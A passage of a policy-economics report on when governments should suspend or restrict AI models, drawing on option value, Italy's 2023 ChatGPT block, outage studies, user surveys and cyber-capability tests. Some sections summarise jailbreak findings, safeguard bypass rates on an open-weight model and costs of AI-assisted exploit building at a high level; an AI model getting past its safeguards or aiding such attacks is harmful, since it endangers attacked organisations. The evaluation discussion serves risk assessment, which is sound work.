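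### Restricting first and learning later

So far the example has treated p as known. In a real emergency, officials might expect to learn much more within days, which can justify a short restriction even when the evidence is too weak to justify a long one.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area. Development cannot be undone, but if society waits, it may learn how valuable the wilderness is. Waiting therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as its three conditions.

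An AI emergency can meet all three conditions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a newly found jailbreak produces working attack programs. If it does, attackers will copy the programs within days and cause $12 billion of expected harm, which a later suspension could not prevent. Testers need three days to find out whether the programs work, and a repair would take 30 days. Suspending access again costs users $30 million a day.

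- Leaving the model open has an expected cost of 5% × $12 billion, or $600 million.
- Suspending it for the full 30 days costs $900 million.
- Suspending it for three days and continuing only if the danger is real costs $90 million, plus a 5% chance of 27 more days at $30 million each. The total is about $131 million.

The 30-day suspension is worse than doing nothing, but the three-day suspension is much better than either. The government would need to think the danger at least 7.5% likely to justify a 30-day suspension, but only about 0.8% likely to justify a three-day suspension with a test. These figures assume that the test gives a clear answer. They also assume that attackers have not already copied the programs, because a suspension would come too late to stop attackers who had.

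Officials have to actually reconsider the restriction at each review. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier management research to argue that a decision made in stages has option value only with a credible right to choose again, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. A three-day suspension that officials renew automatically meets none of these conditions, so they should have to justify it as a long suspension.

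A restriction can also prevent the learning that is supposed to justify it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, some information comes only from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means expanding a technology to see what happens. While a model is suspended for everyone, nobody can find out how often its classifier fails with real users. A government can keep much of this learning by leaving access open to the developer's staff and outside testers. The June order instead barred foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff from access.

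Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the best policy under their assumptions is a cap on how fast a technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator will always want to keep following. Their result concerns technologies whose growth cannot be reversed, which describes open-weight models better than hosted ones. Still, it supports reopening access gradually, with more users admitted as the tests find no problems.

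Irreversibility can also count against a restriction, because a student could miss an exam or a small company could go bankrupt while its main tool is unavailable. Climate economists face the same problem, since both emissions and spending on new power plants are hard to undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and damage comes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon. A dangerous jailbreak causes damage quickly, but people also learn about it quickly, which is a good argument for acting at once and reviewing the restriction within days.

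*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the general preference for keeping options open fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Some AI users are in roughly that position, such as a clinic that can't make up for a week without translation for its patients by translating twice as much the next week.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The rule gives strange results when H is enormous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies greatly strengthen policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of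 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Suppose an official fears that a particular AI model is the black ball. If world output is $100 trillion a year, losing half of it for ten years costs $500 trillion. With e at 20% and C at $30 million, the expected-loss rule supports a full suspension whenever the daily chance of devastation is above about one in three million. No test could distinguish a chance of one in three million from one in 300 million, so the decision would depend entirely on a guess. An official who counts only the dangers of access could justify any restriction this way, even though there might also be a one-in-three-million chance that the same model, if left running, would help scientists stop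 a pandemic.

The economist Robin Hanson makes two further objections in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time, and he worries that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy. The first objection offers little reassurance, because a black ball might arrive without such a trend. The second seems stronger, particularly where the measure is costly and officials can extend it indefinitely.

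Bostrom thinks that restricting access works well against some threats but is useless once the ingredients are widely available, as they are when a model's weights are public. He also describes an early period, perhaps several years, when a dangerous technology still requires expertise and special equipment, and screening a small group of people could noticeably reduce the risk and buy time for other defences. He adds that a society may have only hours or days of warning, so it may need to build its controls before the danger appears and leave them mostly unused, which he admits makes oppression more likely. Identity checks and the ability to switch off individual accounts seem much less dangerous to liberty than the constant surveillance he goes on to discuss.

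Another approach avoids assigning a dollar value to permanent harm. Gan examines a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe, such as 1% a month, and reports the lost services separately. In one version, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. A reader can accept or reject that trade-off without deciding what humanity's future is worth in dollars. But someone still has to measure the monthly risk, so the problem of estimating p remains.

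A sensible compromise for AI emergencies is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive measures. A small chance of vast harm can justify a minimally disruptive targeted measure or a three-day suspension for testing. A long suspension should require proof of the dangerous capability, as the Siracusa Principles also suggest.

### False alarms

Issuing warnings may be rational even if nine in ten are false alarms, as long as people keep responding. Roulston and Smith instead assume that people heed warnings less as false alarms increase. In one version of their model, where precautions cost little and the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That threshold would look far too high if judged only by the cost of precautions and the size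 of the losses.

A suspension doesn't need users' cooperation, because the developer cuts off their access, but false alarms can still weaken later suspensions. After two needless suspensions, a developer may challenge the third in court. Its customers may also move to open-weight models, so the next suspension would contain less of the risk. It is hard to tell which alarms were false, because a suspension that ends without an attack may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat.

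Raising the threshold is only a partial remedy. Roulston and Smith find that it saves less than 5% of expected losses when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, as may well be the case in AI emergencies. They prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let people decide. A government that suspends a model decides for its users, but it could still publish its estimate. If officials said in advance that they thought the danger was 5% likely and that testing would take three days, the suspension would look less like a mistake when the tests found nothing.

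The expected-loss rule gives the best result on average, over many decisions. Stephenson (2025) calculates both the average total loss and how much it varies when someone repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. A weather service makes hundreds of these decisions and can check its record, but a government may face one serious AI emergency in a decade, so it has no record to check and no later decisions to make up for a bad result. Officials therefore have reason to show how their decision would change if p were ten times higher or lower, instead of relying on a single estimate.

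### Equal totals and unequal burdens

In the worked example, C was $30 million because 10 million people each lost $3, but it would be the same if 30,000 people each lost $1,000 and nobody else lost anything. The rule treats the two cases alike, though most people would think the second needs a much stronger justification or some compensation. Measuring losses in money also understates them for poorer users. A loss of $3 is a tenth of the daily income of someone who lives on $30 a day and a hundredth for someone who lives on $300.

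Officials may also leave some people out of the total cost. If 7 million of the 10 million users live abroad, a government that counts only its own residents will estimate C at $9 million instead of $30 million. This error is more likely when an order excludes foreign nationals, because the people who bear most of the cost cannot vote in the country that imposes it.

Economists can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to losses that fall on poorer people or to large individual losses. The choice of weights is a moral judgement, and it is better for officials to state it openly than to use equal weights without saying so. Officials can also reduce the inequality directly by exempting the users who would lose most. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million users run clinics or small businesses that depend on the model and lose $150 a day each, while the others lose about $1.50 each. The 100,000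 then bear half of the total cost. If the developer can verify them and secure their accounts, exempting them halves C and adds little to the risk.

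## Natural experiments and surveys: what people lose when access stops

The worked example used a guess that each user would lose $3 a day without the model. Researchers can replace that guess with evidence by comparing people who lost access to an AI system with similar people who kept it, or by asking users how much money would make up for the loss. The comparison works best when an outside event, called a natural experiment, decides who loses access, because people who give up a tool by choice probably need it less. The most studied natural experiment of this kind took place in Italy in 2023.

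### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the service suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an urgent procedure to stop OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected to how OpenAI had gathered its training data. According to its final decision (Garante Privacy, 2024), it also objected that ChatGPT gave some false information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI meant the service for people over 13, but without age checks younger children could see unsuitable answers.

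The order concerned data, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked all users in Italy and told the authority it would cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The June 2026 order became a general suspension in a similar way.

OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. The authority's full board ratified the president's order on April 8. Three days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, find a proper legal basis for training on it, let people object, and ask users their age. The deadline was April 30, according to Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT*, and OpenAI reopened the service on April 28.

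Unlike the US government in June 2026, the Garante acted under a published law, gave its reasons and told the company what would end the restriction. It is harder to argue that the block was necessary. OpenAI could have made most of the required changes while the service was running, and the Garante could have set the same deadline without cutting off users first. In the block's favour, leaving the service running would have continued the processing that the Garante thought unlawful. The Garante did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law until November 2024, 18 months after the urgent measure ended.

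### Programmers during the block

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and it keeps a public, time-stamped record of what they do. Several teams used that record to compare Italy with its neighbours, using a method called difference in differences. If output in Italy falls by 5% after the block and output in France falls by 2% over the same days, the estimated effect of the block is a fall of 3 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the block, output would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

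Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half from a base of 2.4% over the first two working days, then recovered. Their other measured activity did not change significantly, nor did the work of users without an affiliation.

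*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced this paper, used more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It covered four working days before the block and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Italians were about a third less likely to close an issue, which is a reported bug or task. Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

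Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that novices had been relying on answers they couldn't recognise as faulty. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted people.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different result over a longer period. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. It also reduced learning, measured by the new programming languages developers took up, by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Novices had gained the most productivity from access, which is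 hard to reconcile with the finding that they worked better without it.

Both results may be right if novices first benefited from avoiding bad answers and later missed the help. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the novices' improvement shrank within days. But nobody has shown that this is the explanation, and the two studies also used different measures and comparison countries. For a suspension that lasts weeks, the result from the longer window seems the better guide, because a programmer can spend four days finishing work already under way.

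Many Italians also got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day, then faded over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, harder-to-detect entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week. Circumvention makes a block less effective and also makes people's losses look smaller, because the researchers' "blocked" group includes people who still had ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and think it barely affected their estimates.

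### Investors and analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies whose work lends itself to generative AI with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian companies lost about 9% of their stock-market value during the block. Smaller and newer firms lost more, while the Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly.

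Lost work cannot explain a 9% fall in value. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Unless the estimate reflects something unrelated to the block, investors must have feared something longer-lasting, such as further rules on AI. The exposed firms' share prices did not clearly recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues also attribute to doubts about future regulation. If they are right, part of the cost of a temporary restriction comes from the fear of another. An authority could reduce that cost by saying exactly what it is worried about and what would make it act again.

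A later paper by the same team, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focused on financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. The team used software that detects AI-written text to confirm that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. These analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and forecasts became less accurate. According to the asset manager Mirova, the likelihood of a forecast fell by 10.9% and the number of forecasts by 29.0%. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth.

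### From 2023 to 2026

People depend on AI more than they did in 2023. The share of US adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025, according to survey data reproduced in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). Many businesses have also built AI into products and routines that would now stop without it. For this reason, the Italian estimates are probably too low for 2026.

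However, users had more alternatives in 2026 than in 2023. ChatGPT had few rivals in 2023, although GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, its users could still turn to Anthropic's older models and to competing ones. Restricting one model among many should do less harm than removing the only good chatbot, at least for people whose software can switch models easily.

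OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses but kept its servers running, so people in Italy could still reach them through a VPN. A VPN cannot restore access if a developer switches off a model for everyone. A nationwide block of a hosted model therefore disrupts skilled users less than a full shutdown does, but it is also less effective against skilled attackers.

The Italian case cannot show how much danger a restriction prevents, because the authority acted to protect privacy, not to stop an attack. It also provides little evidence about students, patients or people who use AI at home. Researchers studied programmers and share prices because detailed public records of both already existed.

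### When the service fails by accident

An outage can also serve as a natural experiment, since a technical fault usually has nothing to do with what users were about to do. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that volume was roughly 10% below average. The drop appeared only about half an hour after an outage began, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. It was larger for companies that had news that day.

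Professional investors cut their trading more than private investors did during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), a set of slides on ChatGPT outages, estimates that private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) links outages to hedge funds' returns and finds that funds using generative AI earned 3–5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds that did not. Other investment firms had no significant gain. These studies show that investors used the tool for real work, but a fall in trading is not a welfare loss of the same size, because a trade that would have benefited the buyer may have left the seller worse off.

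One company gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant that suggested replies based on how the best workers handled calls. During outages, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. They had apparently learned some of the answers. The loss from a suspension therefore depends partly on whether people had been learning from the tool or relying on it to do the work.

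Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the opposite effect in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them university students, who agreed to work for four days without AI tools. Participants put off some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their writing. Several found ordinary web search slow, and one hesitated to ask colleagues questions for fear of bothering them with things that are easy to look up. Participants also described benefits, such as understanding their work better and feeling that it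 was their own. All ten were volunteers, and one student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. The study may therefore understate the harm of a suspension, which would also affect people with too much to lose to volunteer.

No published study appears to measure the work lost in the suspension of June 2026. The loss is hard to measure partly because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so no comparable group of users kept access. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, too short to establish how people worked with it. The return of access might be easier to study, because customers got it back at different times and a researcher with usage records could compare them. Governments could make future studies easier by asking developers to keep such records and share them with outside economists.

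### What people would accept to go without AI

Instead of observing people who lose access, researchers can ask people the smallest payment they would accept to give it up. Economists call this willingness to accept and often use it to value free products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed US adults who use generative AI, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month starting the next morning in return for one sum. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

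A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but the answers of many people trace out a curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a standard formula to it:

Share who accept $p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α and β are the values that best fit the formula to the answers. The median value is the payment that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each payment, from $0 to $500.

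In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 a month and the median about $11, up from $98 and around $3 in July 2025. Multiplying the March mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Collis had used the same method to calculate $97 billion for 2024, compared with US revenue of roughly $7 billion for the main companies, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). An update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average person's valuation fell slightly.

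A mean of $124.50 a month is about $4 a day, close to the $3 in the worked example. Switching off every AI tool would cost US consumers about $470 million a day. If officials count only consumers, that is a rough upper limit on C, the daily cost of a restriction. Suspending one model should cost much less, because the survey covered the loss of all of them. Neither people who used several tools nor users of any particular tool valued AI significantly more than others did, which suggests that the average person could switch tools with little loss. But the figures leave out employers' losses, so the cost of suspending a model that many companies have built into their products could still be large.

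The method handles heavy users badly. In the March survey, 12% of people refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, almost half. If their true average were $1,500, the overall mean would be about $245. The cap therefore hides most of the useful information about people who depend on AI. The mean also describes hardly any users, since half would stop for the price of a cheap lunch.

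A high price is also ambiguous, since someone may demand $1,000 to give up an AI tool because it keeps a business alive or because the habit has become hard to break. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for digital addiction. Economists usually accept the values people state, but a regulator could reasonably treat a lost livelihood as more serious than a lost habit. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people who have never spent a month without AI may overestimate or underestimate what they would lose. Oh and colleagues' participants, for instance, had underestimated how long their work would take without it.

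### Who loses most

Frequent use was the best predictor of a high value in the choice experiment. The median was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, and using AI for work added about $9. Income made little difference, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues detected no effect from having a college degree or living in a rural area. But a survey of 1,908 people provides little information about small groups, which include some of the people with the most at stake.

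Be My Eyes, a Danish company, connects blind people with sighted volunteers over video. In 2023 it added an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that describes photographs. A blind person who loses the assistant can still ask a volunteer to read a food label, but may no longer be able to read a bank letter without showing it to a stranger. People with dyslexia or limited speech who use AI to write are in a similar position, because their alternative is often to ask another person. Oh and colleagues' participants found asking for help socially awkward after years without needing to, and a disabled person may have to do it many times a day. No one appears to have measured these losses.

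Health is a more common use. In January 2026 OpenAI claimed that over 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten of these conversations happened outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI benefits from such figures, and they don't show whether the answers helped. Researchers at Oxford gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and let some of them consult chatbots. The chatbot users were no better at identifying the condition than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. The models were from 2024, so the result may be out of date, but it suggests that many people could manage a short suspension by returning to other sources.

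When access stops, clinics may lose more than individual patients do. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, published in 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly. If those clinics suddenly lost the tool, errors would presumably return to about their earlier level, or exceed it if staff had grown used to being checked. These results strengthen the case for exempting clinics from temporary restrictions.

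Students are among the heaviest users of AI. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 92% of undergraduates said they used it. Economists working with OpenAI analysed ChatGPT conversations and found that about a tenth of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. The harm to students from a suspension depends heavily on its timing. In August it might do them little harm and could help those who had been copying answers. In the week before a final exam, it would hurt students who had come to rely on the tool, as those in the Turkish experiment did.

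The evidence on small firms is too thin to fully support the usual claims about them. Bertomeu and colleagues found that smaller and newer Italian companies lost more value, but they studied listed firms with a median value of €315 million, far larger than a café or a three-person design studio. Among investors, large professionals reacted more strongly to outages than private investors did. A small firm is at greater risk mainly because it has fewer ways to absorb a shock. A freelance translator with one tool and four clients, for example, cannot pay a second supplier or assign staff to do the work by hand, as a bank can.

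There is a similar gap between use and evidence in poorer countries. The same analysis of ChatGPT found that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. A World Bank team that ran a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot in Nigeria reported learning gains of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is large for such a short programme. Where teachers and doctors are scarce, people have fewer alternatives if access stops. The choice experiments cover only US adults, and repeating them abroad would not settle how much people in poorer countries lose, because measuring losses in money understates what poorer people lose.

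### People attached to one system

A similar model is an adequate substitute for most purposes, but not for people who have formed a relationship with a particular one. On the Replika app, users build an AI companion, often a romantic one. In February 2023 the Garante ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and the same month Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. The app kept running, but many users felt that their companion had become someone else. Moderators of a large Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed users' posts and ran experiments, and found that people who felt the companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it. In March Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

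Users reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and their protests led the company to restore the older model to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time after two weeks' notice. It estimated that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people.

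People disagree about how much weight these attachments deserve. In a month-long trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with about 1,000 people, heavier use of ChatGPT was associated with more loneliness and dependence, though it was unclear which caused which. Some users may be better off in the long run without a companion. But an emergency order is a bad way to take it away, because it gives them no time to prepare and comes when the news is frightening and many people would want to talk to someone. A developer that has to suspend a companion could at least preserve the conversations, say whether the same version will come back, and direct users to human help.

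### Losses that people can make up later

A restriction does much less harm if people can do the missed work afterwards. If a programmer's output fell by 6.4% for four weeks, as in Bonabi and colleagues' estimate, making up the shortfall over the next four weeks would take about half an hour a day. Other losses can't be recovered, but some of them are easy to prevent.

| Loss | Can people make it up? | What would reduce it |
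|---|---|---|
| Postponed paperwork, code or research | Mostly, within weeks | More time |
| A missed exam, application or bid | Often not | Moving the deadline |
| A small firm's customers | Some return | Early notice, access to an older model |
| A wrong or late medical decision | Sometimes never | Exempting clinics, staffed phone lines |
| A companion's character and memories | Only if the developer restores the same version | Saved conversations, a stated return date |

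Losses that begin as delays can become permanent as a restriction continues. A company can postpone its accounts for a week, but after two months it may have missed a tax deadline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly warn that people might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month.

The stopping rule was based on a constant daily cost for each restriction, which now looks too simple. In the worked example, the targeted measure cost $0.3 million a day, and the best time to lift it was after about 41 days. If that daily cost doubled every 30 days as backlogs grew and deadlines passed, the best time would be after about 29 days.

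## Capability tests and incident records: how much a restriction contains

Containment, the term e in the expected-loss rule, depends on what attackers can still do after they lose access to a model. Testers can estimate it by giving the same dangerous task to the restricted model, to other models that would stay available, and to people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in performance between the restricted model and the best alternative measures the marginal risk. The smaller that difference is, the less a restriction can contain.

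### Same task, different tools

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser and records how far it gets toward turning each into a working attack. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test on Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A restriction on one of those models in July would therefore have withheld an ability that the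 best open models lacked.

The gap was much smaller for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic ran ExploitBench on it and on Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could explain. If the difference is real and every attacker switched from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, withholding Mythos Preview would prevent only about a tenth of the successful attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter control of such models, so a repeat by an outside tester would be useful.

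Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks that builds on the same comparison. Anthropic proposes four criteria, which are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. The first matters most for a restriction, because a jailbreak that adds very little to existing tools cannot justify a suspension, however high it scores on the other three. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak found in Fable 5 added very little.

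Test scores can overstate or understate what an attacker can do with a model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results overstate what a member of the public could get from those models. The results may also understate what a weaker model can do for an attacker who keeps trying. The two institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable US models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance per run needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, and one with a seven-in-ten chance needs two. If each run costs around $46, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2,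 then 22 runs cost about $1,000.

The simulated network has no active defenders, and a failed run has no consequences. A real company might notice the first failure and block later attempts. The gap between models therefore probably matters more against a well-defended bank than against a small clinic with old software.

Comparisons with people are rarer. Kumari also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two publicly known flaws into a working attack. It took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40. Such an attack has therefore become cheap, but the marginal risk also depends on how long a skilled person would have needed without the model.

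Better tests take time and money, so there must be a limit on how many an authority may demand. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that under EU law an obligation to test a model must itself be suitable, necessary and balanced. During an emergency, the sensible first step is to test whether other publicly available models can do the task in the reported jailbreak. This is cheap and can show within a day or so that a suspension would achieve nothing. Trials with human volunteers take months, so governments should run them before an emergency.

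### How soon a substitute appears

Other developers keep improving their models while one model is offline. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the leading model on average. It measured ability with an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

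The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI generously counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When the open model's estimated score had to exceed the older leader's, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

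An index of general ability can hide differences between subjects, so the figures for hacking are more useful here. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest normally need ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer network attacks, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and thinks more effort to get the best out of the open models might have raised their scores slightly.

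Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive hacking tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models but did not express the difference as a lag. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

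That last estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced it. If Barry counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the best closed ones of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The estimates probably differ because Anthropic's closest comparison comes from one test, while Epoch AI's index combines several. Epoch AI put together about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview had been a major advance in building attacks. A government that has to decide quickly should probably give more weight to the combined index, but the single test could be the better guide if the feared attack closely resembles it.

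A restriction can cover the whole lag only if it starts on the day the model comes out. If the lag is six months, restricting a new model can withhold its special abilities for up to six months, but restricting a five-month-old model can withhold them for about a month. Fable 5 was three days old when the June order arrived, so on this measure almost the whole lag remained.

A competitor's closed model can arrive much sooner than an open one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Both models appeared in April 2026. Suspending one company's model might therefore lose its effect within weeks if an attacker could use the other company's.

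But an attacker who switches to the competitor would have to get past its safeguards too, while honest users can switch without this difficulty. Restricting one hosted model can thus hinder attackers more than honest users, as long as the remaining models' safeguards work. GLM-5.3 weakens this argument considerably, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

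Attackers may lack the equipment to run a large open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer take up to a year to match the leading ones. A restriction could therefore hold back a lone amateur for longer than an organised group, although the amateur can rent a server. None of these lags accounts for people who bypass the restriction itself, as many Italians did with VPNs in 2023.

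### What the extra months are worth

The worked example assumed that containment halves every 30 days. The evidence on open models suggests a slower decline, at least when the restricted model is new and its closed competitors have good safeguards. If containment stays constant for five months, while repairs still halve the daily chance of an attack every 20 days, the best time to lift the targeted measure is after about 68 days instead of 41. Repairs would still make the restriction unnecessary well before an open substitute appears.

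AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This seems right, but unless defenders also repair those weaknesses, the restriction only postpones the danger.

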